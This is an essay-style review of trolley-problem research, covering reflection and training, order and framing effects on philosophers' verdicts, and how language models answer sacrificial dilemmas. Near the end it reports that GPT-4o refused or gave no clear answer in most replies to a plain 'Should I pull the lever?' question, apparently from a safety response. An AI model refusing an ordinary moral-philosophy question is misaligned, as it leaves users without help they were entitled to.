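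Some psychologists have built this idea into the hybrid model, a rival to Greene's theory. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) explains that, in this model, the wish to save more lives can be just as automatic as the aversion to killing. People start with whichever is stronger, and further thought is most likely to change their answer when the two are about equally strong.

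In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that ordinary moral ideas explain laypeople's pro-sacrifice verdicts better than a utilitarian outlook does. This is another reason to doubt that careful thought leads towards utilitarianism. A person who thinks hard about the footbridge case may be weighing a duty to rescue against a duty not to kill, both of which she already accepted, and more thought might settle the conflict either way.

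If this is right, it's not surprising that most philosophers refuse to push. But reflection then explains less well why they differ from other people. If it moves as many people towards pushing as away from it, the average doesn't change. Reflection could explain why philosophers are less willing to push than the Moral Machine's visitors only if it moved people mainly away from pushing, and why they are more willing than the volunteers of 2003 only if it moved people mainly towards it. So we need to find out which way reflective people lean, and whether reflection is the cause.

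### Whether reflective people answer differently

Byrd's two studies provide the main evidence that includes philosophers. Byrd recruited 594 people in 2014 through a philosophy blog, and 705 in 2019 through blogs, a mailing list and an online marketplace for paid tasks. A little under half of the 1,299 participants had a doctorate in philosophy or were studying for one. All participants took a reflection test and gave their views on a range of philosophical questions, including the switch case.

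People who did better on the reflection test were more willing to turn the trolley. The correlation with the number of right answers was 0.14 in 2014. In 2019 it was 0.15 for the same three puzzles and 0.19 for a longer test with 14 less familiar ones. These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers.

Reflective people also showed no greater preference for consequentialism over deontology. If reflection made people turn the trolley by converting them to consequentialism, more reflective people should have favored that theory more.

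Byrd then checked whether reflection still predicted the trolley verdict among people who were alike in other ways. Both studies accounted for philosophical training, gender and personality, and the 2019 study also accounted for age, numeracy (skill with numbers), logical ability and attitudes to open-minded thinking. With these factors included, neither the number of right answers nor the number of tempting wrong ones was a statistically significant predictor of the verdict in either study.

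But the link may not have vanished in both. Byrd entered the right answers and the tempting wrong answers as separate predictors, although someone who avoids the tempting answer nearly always gives the right one. A real link could therefore be split between the two predictors, leaving each too weak to be significant. We can estimate the combined link by calculating what Byrd's figures imply when one answer changes from the tempting one to the right one.

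| Study | Rise in support for turning, before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (3 puzzles) | 0.16 standard deviations per puzzle | 0.12 |
| 2019 (14 puzzles) | 0.06 standard deviations per puzzle | −0.01 |

About three-quarters of the link remained after the controls in 2014, though it may have been too weak to rule out chance, and none remained in 2019. The most likely reason for the difference is the extra controls used in 2019. One of them, open-minded thinking, was the best predictor of the verdict in that analysis (a standardised coefficient of 0.16, on a scale similar to a correlation). Byrd measured it by asking people how much they agreed, for example, that people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence.

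A supporter of the reflection explanation could object that being willing to revise one's beliefs is a large part of being reflective, so controlling for it removes some of the reflectiveness that the explanation is about. That seems right to me, but the explanation then depends on what people report about their own attitudes, not on how well they catch their own mistakes.

People with a philosophy doctorate, or studying for one, were still slightly more willing to turn the trolley than others with similar scores, although in 2019 the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the difference may be due to wording, because philosophers had to choose between "straight" and "turn", while everyone else read a short story ending "Do you pull the switch?", which can sound like a request to predict what one would do.

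The largest gap in these studies is that Byrd did not ask about the footbridge case. By Greene's account, people feel little aversion in the switch case that reasoning would need to override, so reflection might matter more in the footbridge case.

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, cover a wider range of dilemmas. In eight studies with 4,204 people, they measured reasoning with questionnaires about thinking style, problem-solving tasks and brain scans. People who were better at reasoning, or more inclined to do it, tended to give more pro-sacrifice verdicts.

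Patil and colleagues tested whether good reasoners are simply less troubled by harming people. They used process dissociation, which separates concern for outcomes (U) from aversion to harm (D). Better reasoners had a higher U, but their D was no lower. They seem to give more weight to the lives saved while minding the killing as much as anyone else. This is the best evidence for Greene's side, though it can't show that reasoning causes the verdicts.

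In *Not all who ponder count costs* (2019), Byrd and Conway separated arithmetic puzzles from logical ones and found a more complicated pattern. In an arithmetic puzzle, people might have to work out the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. In a logical puzzle, they might have to judge whether it follows that roses are flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. It doesn't follow, even though roses are flowers. Success on arithmetic puzzles predicted only the tendency to maximise good outcomes, while success on logical puzzles predicted both that tendency and the tendency to reject harm.

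The standard reflection test consists of arithmetic puzzles, so some of its link with pro-sacrifice verdicts may come from comfort with numbers. People who reflect well on logic problems may feel a stronger pull both toward the sacrifice and toward avoiding harm, and in an ordinary dilemma the two would partly cancel out. Patil and colleagues found no link between reasoning and aversion to harm, perhaps because they combined many different measures of reasoning.

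### Experiments that prompt or prevent reflection

To test whether reflection changes verdicts, researchers have to make some people reflect more than others. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene had some participants take a reflection test before judging a set of dilemmas, expecting that catching a mistake in a puzzle would make them warier of their first reactions. These participants gave more pro-sacrifice verdicts than those who had not taken the test first.

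Two attempts to repeat the experiment, by Cova and colleagues (2018) and Boyce and colleagues (2023), failed, according to FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications. Rehren's list of studies gives the original samples as 92 and 72 people, and Cova and colleagues' as 298. An experiment that divides 92 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so if the true effect is small, the original result was probably due to chance or overstated the effect.

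In *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples*, Byrd (2025) reports a preregistered experiment that varied whether American participants took the reflection test before or after judging ten thought experiments from ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mind. Taking the test first made no difference to their verdicts, but those who judged the thought experiments first did better on the test.

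This second finding suggests that thinking about philosophical cases can make people more reflective, at least for a few minutes. Philosophers' high scores could then partly result from doing philosophy, and a correlation between scores and verdicts would not show that reflection produced the verdicts.

Other researchers have tried to prevent reflection by giving people a second task, known as a cognitive load. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of Greene's theory, describes one such experiment by Greene's own team. While participants read and judged dilemmas such as the footbridge, they watched a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever a 5 appeared. Zheng and colleagues report that the extra task slowed pro-sacrifice verdicts by about three-quarters of a second, but did not slow refusals or significantly change what people decided. The delay suggests that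 people do some extra thinking before they accept a sacrifice, but it isn't evidence that they would have refused without the extra thinking.

In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, 102 students memorised a pattern of dots while deciding whether they would carry out a sacrifice. Those with a complicated pattern were more willing to do so than those with a simple one, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. The researchers suggest that recognising one's responsibility for a death takes thought, and that the harder task interfered with it. Each group had only about 50 people, so the result needs repeating.

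Experiments with time limits have not supported the theory either. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) made 543 people answer quickly and 559 wait before answering. The hurried group accepted 48.6% of the sacrifices and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the switch case, the figures were 66% and 59%, which also runs against Greene's prediction, but this was only one of several dilemmas in the study.

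Patil and colleagues cite 12 papers in which limiting or encouraging reasoning had the effect Greene predicts, and 10 in which it did not. A count like this gives a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 1,000. Rehren's meta-analysis instead combines the results of 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. To change how much people reasoned, the studies set time limits, added a second task, tired people out beforehand (for instance by depriving them of sleep), or told them to think carefully. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) told both philosophers and non-philosophers to think carefully.

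The combined effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant. Rehren also found no significant effect for dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the agent harms someone directly, but does not report the direction of the effect there. Four further studies lacked the figures needed to include them, and none had found a significant effect either. With so many participants, a large and consistent effect should have been easy to see.

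But these methods may not control reflection very well. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) points out that a limit of five to ten seconds leaves plenty of time for more than a gut reaction, and that participants can start thinking while they read the instructions, before the clock starts. Many of the studies in Rehren's collection did not check whether their method had worked. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that these ways of encouraging or limiting reflection have little effect on verdicts, but weaker evidence that reflection itself has little effect.

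### What happens when people look for reasons

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tried to change what people thought about rather than how long they thought. They told some participants to trust their gut reactions and others to look for reasons to justify their answers. Looking for reasons is closer to what philosophers do than solving puzzles or waiting for a timer.

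Everyone judged 12 stories in four versions each, for a total of 48 dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) gives the example of a hospital director treating a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug that will kill her. In the other two, the director can save her by sending her home, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to other people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other.

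The researchers compared answers across the four versions to estimate how much people's verdicts depended on the consequences and how much on moral norms, such as the norm against killing the student. The score for sensitivity to norms runs from 0 to 1. Only one version has the structure of a trolley case, in which killing someone brings the better outcome.

| Experiment | Participants | Sensitivity to norms (gut → reasons) | Effect size (standard deviations) | Trolley-type sacrifices accepted (gut → reasons) |
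|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.54 | 44% → 42% |
| 2 | 249 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.36 | 44% → 43% |
| 3 | 503, including a third group | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.36 | 39% → 35% |

Looking for reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but significantly more sensitive to consequences only in the second. In the third experiment, another group thought about their gut reactions, and they were no more sensitive to norms than the group that simply followed theirs. All three groups took about 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma, including reading time, so the difference in sensitivity to norms came from what they thought about.

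This is a serious problem for the view that careful reasoning favours sacrifice, but it gives less support to the view that careful reasoning turns people against pushing. Acceptance of trolley-type sacrifices fell in every experiment, but never by a statistically significant amount. Much of the increase in sensitivity to norms came from other versions of the stories. In the first experiment, for example, people who looked for reasons were more willing to rescue someone even when this put others at greater risk (64%, compared with 56% of those who followed their gut). They had become more committed to helping the person in front of them, which is different from becoming more opposed to killing one person to save five.

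### How much of the gap reflection could explain

We can use Byrd's correlations to estimate roughly how much reflection could raise philosophers' willingness to push. On the three-puzzle test, Byrd's 2014 participants averaged 2.34 right answers, compared with 1.39 for a large sample of online workers and 1.01 for residents of New Haven, Connecticut. That puts them about one standard deviation ahead of the public. If the strongest correlation, 0.19, is entirely due to reflection, this lead would raise support for sacrifice by 0.19 standard deviations. When about 20% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, one standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so the increase would be about 8 points.

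Philosophers are 17 points more willing to push than the volunteers of 2003, so on these assumptions reflection could explain at most about half of that gap. The assumptions are generous, since the correlation disappeared after controls in 2019 and the experiments give little sign that reflection causes the verdicts. But the correlation of 0.19 comes from the switch case, and the link might be stronger in the footbridge case. To explain all 17 points, the correlation would have to be about 0.43, roughly as strong as the one between philosophers' consequentialism and their willingness to push.

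Philosophers are also 23 points less willing to push than the Moral Machine's visitors. If reflection makes people more willing to push, as Greene argues, this gap is harder to explain. If reflection raises philosophers' support for pushing by 8 points, something else has to lower it by 31.

Reflection might instead lower support by leading people to find reasons against pushing. Ng and colleagues found that support was at most 4 points lower among people who looked for reasons than among people who followed their gut. Even if that difference was real and applied fully to the footbridge, it would leave 19 of the 23 points unexplained. So whether reflection raises or lowers support, the amount that researchers have measured or produced probably explains no more than a few points of the difference.

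Philosophers may have reached their verdicts over years, by testing principles against dozens of cases and answering other people's objections. No experiment has tried to reproduce so long a process, and half a minute of thought is a poor substitute for it. But such long reflection is hard to distinguish from training, because philosophers do most of it with the cases and arguments they learned in their education. To reflect in the same way, a layperson would need something closer to a philosophy course than a few extra minutes with the question.

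## Whether philosophers' verdicts are more stable than other people's

The order in which people read two cases has no bearing on whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge. If training or reflection has given philosophers better judgment, irrelevant details like this should sway them less than they sway other people. Philosophers who have only learned the accepted answers should also be steady, at least on famous cases, because they can repeat what they remember. If philosophers differ because of the traits that led them into philosophy, their verdicts might or might not be steadier. Unusual stability among philosophers would therefore fit more than one explanation. But if irrelevant details sway philosophers as much as anyone else, that counts against the idea that they are especially good at judging cases.

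### The expertise defence

Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims with surveys and experiments, have found that many irrelevant factors influence laypeople's verdicts, including the order of the cases and how a question describes the outcome. Some conclude that philosophers should stop treating verdicts on imagined cases as evidence. The most popular reply is the expertise defence, which holds that findings about laypeople's intuitions don't apply to philosophers, because they are experts. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, explains that supporters often compare philosophers with mathematicians and physicists, whom nobody doubts just because untrained people make mistakes in maths and physics.

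Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to be affected by irrelevant factors. Supporters have offered reasons to expect this. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions, and Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think a more precise account of philosophical expertise can partly vindicate the defence. But the question is largely empirical, and several teams have now tested philosophers directly.

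### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. One pair was the switch case and a version of the footbridge case that they called Push. Some participants read Push first and others the switch case first. They rated how morally good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of each group who rated the two acts the same.

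| Group | Switch case first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |

Changing the order changed philosophers' verdicts by 19 percentage points and the other groups' by 15 or 16, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among 91 philosophers who had a doctorate and specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the change was 25 points.

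The order of the cases mostly affected judgments about the switch case. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) describes how people who read Push first tend to call the push bad and then call turning the trolley similarly bad. People who read the switch case first tend to find turning the trolley acceptable but still condemn the push, so they rate the two acts differently.

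These philosophers may have answered too quickly or not known the cases well, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed a second experiment in which expertise would be most likely to make judgments stable. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and either Push or Drop, the version with the trapdoor. Turning the trolley got an average rating of 3.2 from people who read the switch case first, on the good side of the midpoint of 4, and 4.2 from people who read it second, on the bad side. Order changed the ratings less for Push (5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second) and Drop (4.8 and 4.3).

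The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long as the rest and were more likely to rate the two acts differently, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The order also mattered no less to the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand, or the 20% who considered themselves experts on these issues.

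Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being more stable than other philosophers. When the switch case came first, 26% of specialists rated the two acts the same, compared with 56% when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among specialists is not enough to conclude that they are less stable, because the comparison included only 99 of them and was one of many.

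The 2015 figures are slightly more favorable to philosophers in general than the paper's title suggests. Assuming equal numbers read the cases in each order, putting the switch case second raised the share who rated the two acts the same by about 14 points among philosophers and roughly 25 points among other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report this difference as a trend that was not statistically significant. Philosophers may have a modest advantage, but the 2012 results leaned slightly the other way, and the average ratings of the individual cases in 2015 showed no sign of one.

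Kauppinen objects that philosophers argue about whether these acts are permissible, while both experiments asked how bad they are. Someone can think both acts are impermissible and still think one is worse. This is a fair objection to the scale, but the order effect doesn't depend on the scale, because the same effect appeared in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked what one ought to do.

### Whether principles shift too

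Philosophers' unsteady verdicts on cases matter more because their principles were unsteady too. At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, when all the philosophers had read the same cases in different orders, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, as a version of double effect implies. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case before Push, 62% said that it is, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

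The questionnaire also included a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave equally badly but only one does serious harm, such as a drunk driver who hits a girl and another who hits a tree. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed double effect when the order of the cases in both pairs encouraged people to distinguish them, compared with 28% when the order encouraged people to treat them alike. The figures for those with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel takes this to mean that some philosophers reach their verdicts under the same influences as everyone else and then choose principles to justify them.

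That result would seriously damage the expertise defence, but the 2015 experiment did not reproduce it. In that experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading the switch case first and 62% after reading it second. The two questionnaires differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took the 2015 version under conditions close to the original, too few to rule out the earlier effect.

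One result in 2015 suggested that the cases had influenced philosophers' principles. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said it is morally better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So the results are mixed, and the fall from 70% to 28% is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

### People saved and people killed

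Wording can influence philosophers even more than order does. In the 2015 experiment, participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die instead. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% chose it when they read about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

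These answers might be defensible if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and the number of deaths as a minimum too, because the safe programme would then look better in one version and worse in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers about the second disaster just as much, but it affected them less. Experts on this kind of problem should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

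Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of influences by giving moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each built around a different known bias. One scenario, called Focus, resembles the switch case. A shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and Carl can lure it away by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement that Carl should make the noise. Some saw a version that mentioned that the five would be saved, and others saw one that mentioned that the fisherman would be killed.

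Across the five scenarios, the changes influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but chance could explain the difference. The disease scenario had the largest effect and was the only one that significantly influenced philosophers. The wording of Focus also significantly influenced laypeople. By a looser statistical standard, four of the five changes affected laypeople and three affected philosophers.

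Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases, most notably Focus. This is the best experimental evidence for the expertise defence, but it isn't strong. When Schwitzgebel asked about the statistics, Wiegmann acknowledged that the Focus result would no longer be significant after correcting for the testing of several biases, though Wiegmann would still bet on it. Even if the advantage is real, Horvath and Wiegmann think it offers little comfort, because philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which influences they resist.

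One commenter questioned whether the wording of Focus is irrelevant, since mentioning the fisherman's death might suggest that Carl intends to kill. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests this, and that if laypeople infer it, they have misunderstood the case and philosophers at least read it more accurately.

The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier finding. Tobia and colleagues had reported that philosophers and laypeople respond in opposite ways to whether they or someone else would do the killing. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for the same kind of effect and found no significant effect in either group. They also mention another failed attempt to replicate the original result.

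### Adding options to the footbridge case

In the experiments on order, verdicts on the footbridge case moved less than verdicts on the switch case, but footbridge verdicts are easier to move when people have more options to choose from. Wiegmann and Meyer used a story in which a train is heading for nine railway workers. In the basic version, Carl can either do nothing or push one heavy worker off a bridge to stop the train. The longer version adds four other ways to save the nine, which would kill two, three, four or five people. He could, for example, drop two workers through a trapdoor, or turn the train onto a track where it would kill five. When laypeople judged the basic version first, 29% said in that version that Carl should push, compared with 74% of those who had already judged the longer version.

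Wiegmann, Meyer and Horvath then compared laypeople with expert moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*. Adding options made people more favourable to pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than the laypeople. Kauppinen reports that 32% of the ethicists accepted the push when they judged the basic version first. When the version with added options came first, 49% accepted the push there, and 55% then accepted it in the basic version.

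The order of the cases seems to determine whether most ethicists accept the push. This instability is more serious than in the switch case, where most philosophers favour turning the trolley whichever case they see first.

Kauppinen replies that six options are more than anyone can compare intuitively, which is why most ethicists avoid such cases. The option of dropping two people may also make pushing one look good by comparison. These effects could well explain the 49%, but they explain the 55% less well, because by then the ethicists were judging a simple case of the kind they use all the time.

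It is also unclear which of the ethicists' answers the order distorted. Unger, who first proposed adding options, thought that the usual intuition against pushing is misleading and that the longer version exposes this. If he is right, the ethicists who saw the longer version first judged the footbridge case better than the others did.

### Why the first case affects the second

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier research, order affected only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when these acts came after one that people normally reject. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same pattern in a new sample of 162 people recruited online. Those who had just read Push rated turning the trolley about 0.6 standard deviations less acceptable, but those who had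 just read the switch case did not rate the push more acceptable.

Greene's dual-process theory suggests that people's horror at the push lingers and affects their next verdict. Mihailov and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, by Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann, based on how people picture causes. In Push, the act leads to the man's death, which leads to the rescue. In the switch case, turning the trolley causes the rescue and the death separately, and people normally concentrate on the rescue. If they have just read Push, they are already thinking about an act that leads to a death, so they notice the same connection in the switch case. Reading the switch case first can't draw their attention away from the death in Push, because there the act leads to the rescue only through the death.

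To separate the two explanations, Mihailov and colleagues used dilemmas about teacups instead of people. In one experiment, 311 participants judged whether to break one cup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. Order still affected their verdicts, which counts against the emotional explanation, because a broken cup is unlikely to horrify anyone. But order now affected both verdicts, including the one on throwing the cup, and the causal explanation had not predicted that either.

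The cause of the effect matters to the expertise defence. Horror left over from Push is not evidence about whether it is right to turn a trolley. But the fact that turning it will kill someone is morally important, and a person who notices this more clearly after reading Push has not simply made a mistake. Kauppinen offers a similar explanation, in which Push draws attention to the reasons against harming people and the switch case draws attention to the number of lives at stake. People then respond to real moral reasons but give too much weight to whichever is most prominent. Kauppinen argues that philosophers can correct for this by comparing each case with many others, as Kamm and Thomson do.

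### Whether philosophers learn from the first case

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that some apparent order effects may be reasonable responses to new information. Thomson changed her mind about the switch case after thinking about a bystander who could sacrifice himself instead. Even if her new verdict was wrong, letting one case inform her verdict on another was not a bias.

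Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from a short questionnaire about cases they already know. This is plausible, but a more direct test is whether the order of the cases still affects people's views after they have read both. If people are only learning from the cases, it shouldn't, because they all have the same information by then. In most of these experiments, participants rated the first case before they saw the second and couldn't revise their rating. Someone who rated turning the trolley 3.2 might have wanted to change it to 4.2 after reading Push.

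The question about double effect passes this test because philosophers answered it after they had read everything. Horne and Livengood accept it as a measure of a genuine order effect. But it is also the result that did not replicate in 2015, which weakens Schwitzgebel's side of the argument. The hypothesis that philosophers learn from the first case is therefore harder to dismiss than the main results suggest. An experiment that let philosophers revise both ratings at the end could settle the question.

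Horne and Livengood add that order also affects perception, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the mere existence of order effects proves little, and that their size and frequency matter more. In his studies with Cushman, order shifted opinion by roughly 10 to 20 points on every type of case they tested.

The effect of wording in the disease problem is much harder to explain as learning. People who read that 200 of 600 people will be saved have the same information from the start as people who read that 400 will die, as long as both groups take the numbers to be exact.

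### Whether the experiments test the right skill

Rini expects philosophers to simply remember their verdicts on famous cases, which makes it odd that the order of the cases affects their answers at all. She suggests that some may never have formed an opinion, and that others may know their opinions are unstable. The second group is less worrying, because they presumably won't base a theory on verdicts they don't trust. Schwitzgebel points to the 2015 results, in which philosophers who said they had stable opinions were no steadier than the rest. Rini answers that calling an opinion stable in a survey is a poor guide to which intuitions philosophers would rely on in their work, and that researchers should test the people who build arguments on these cases.

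Schwitzgebel and Cushman would be surprised if the order of the dilemmas swayed someone like Thomson, but they have not yet found a level of expertise that protects people from this effect. Schwitzgebel also argues that it would not be enough for a few leading specialists to have stable judgments, because whether their ideas succeed depends on a much larger group of readers, philosophers like those who took part in the experiments.

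Kauppinen thinks philosophers' skill lies in judging cases in context, which would explain why they show no advantage on a bare questionnaire. He adds that philosophers give less weight to intuitions they know to be weak. But Rini warned him that philosophers who approach a case with a theory in mind are also the most likely to see what suits their theory. Kauppinen also doubts that this skill can be tested except by judging philosophers' work, so a sceptic has little reason to believe in it.

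Kauppinen also relies on colleagues to catch mistakes, but they can correct one person's error more easily than an error that everyone shares. Mike Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggests that the whole profession may have been subject to an order effect. Most moral philosophers think the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop case, which Thomson introduced alongside the switch case. When Otsuka showed undergraduates a footbridge case and then a variant of the loop case, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to turn the trolley. Perhaps philosophers would think so too if the loop case had first appeared in an article about footbridges. Otsuka's evidence is weak, since it comes from a show of hands in a lecture. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong connection between the order in which authors present the cases and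 the views they defend.

### What a stable verdict would show

Even if philosophers' verdicts turned out to be much more stable than other people's, they could still be wrong. A utilitarian who always says that the man should be pushed and a Kantian who always says that he should not are both consistent, but at least one of them is mistaken, and no experiment on order or wording will show which. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that warning philosophers about the order effect might make their answers more stable without bringing them any closer to the truth.

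Instability, on the other hand, does prove some error, if the questions have right answers and order is irrelevant to them. But it may prove only a little. In the PhilPapers survey, seeing the footbridge question first lowered support for switching from about 89% to 78% among philosophers who picked a side, so at least 11 in every 100 would change their answer with the order. Each of them must be wrong in one order but could be right in the other, so if both orders are equally common, the order effect by itself guarantees only five or six wrong answers in every 100. For the ethicists who judged the train with and without extra options, the equivalent figure is about 12.

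Disagreement among philosophers implies far more error than this. Among those who picked a side on the footbridge case, 28% favored pushing and 72% opposed it. If one of these answers is right, at least 28% of these philosophers are wrong, however stable their views are.

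## Whose verdicts should guide AI systems

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a verdict on a sacrificial dilemma to almost anyone who asks. Developers influence those verdicts through the texts they train the models on and the answers they reward, even if they have not decided whose morality the models should follow.

### What language models answer

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models that were current in spring 2026. Each model judged each scenario three times, and Madur used the majority answer. The table gives the verdicts with the models' extra reasoning mode off or at its minimum.

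| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |

The five models rank the three cases in the same order as people do, but their answers don't show whether they are closer to philosophers or to the public. One of the five accepts pushing the man, and five models are too few to rule out any of the survey results, which range from 11% among the 2003 volunteers to 51% among the Moral Machine visitors. The models also aren't independent, because they were trained on much of the same text.

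Models are more uniform than either group on the switch case. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested 14 models from six companies, and all 14 pulled the lever. In the online game that supplied the scenarios, 73% of 15.3 million votes were for pulling it. Among philosophers who picked a side, about one in six would not turn the trolley. Someone who consulted several models could easily conclude that nobody holds that minority view.

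Players of the game also voted on whether they would divert the trolley onto themselves, and only 38% of the votes were for doing so. Every model chose to sacrifice itself. A system with no life to lose risks little by making that choice, and the players' answers may be a more accurate guide to what people would do.

In Madur's study, all five models labelled their reasoning utilitarian in the switch case, but four of them labelled it deontological in the footbridge case, so their stated reasons don't reveal a settled moral theory. Claude and GPT-5.5 nevertheless applied the principle against using a victim as a means of saving others more consistently than most philosophers do. Both models rejected the footbridge and loop cases, whereas few of the philosophers who endorsed that principle in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment applied it to the loop case.

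This consistency may not extend beyond famous cases, which, as Madur points out, the models have almost certainly seen in their training data. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's. When the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning, people changed their ratings but the models largely did not. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models rated the two about the same. A model that rejects pushing the man may therefore be repeating a textbook answer, as the Warsaw philosophy students seem to have done with cases about knowledge.

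Models also do not seem to be moving towards the public's views as they improve. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's moral judgements rest on several separate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample, and the more capable models differed more.

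### How the wording changes the answers

Rewording the trolley question can reverse a model's verdict. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put several versions of the trolley and footbridge questions to four older OpenAI models, 100 times per version. The first version only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or its footbridge equivalent. Another described the whole situation, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of the sacrifice.

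| Model | Switch: named | Switch: described | Switch: "permissible" | Footbridge: named | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies, so its 14% support for turning the trolley doesn't show strong opposition. Himmelreich thinks that the wording "Should I" triggered a safety response because it sounds like a request for advice. When the question was about permissibility, nearly all of the replies favoured turning the trolley. An earlier study by Pfeffer and colleagues used only the "Should I" wording and concluded that a model built to reason before answering was more utilitarian than GPT-4o.

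Refusals can't fully explain the footbridge results. When the question only named the problem, 5 of o3's 45 clear answers (11%) favored pushing. When the question described the situation, at least 61% of its clear answers did. Fuller descriptions have a similar effect on people, but the models, like philosophers, presumably already know the story.

Some of the answers were hardly verdicts. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" in the switch case even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". GPT-4o's support for turning the trolley fell from 30% to 14% when Himmelreich repeated the question to the same version of the model nine days later. OpenAI may have changed a safety filter in the meantime.

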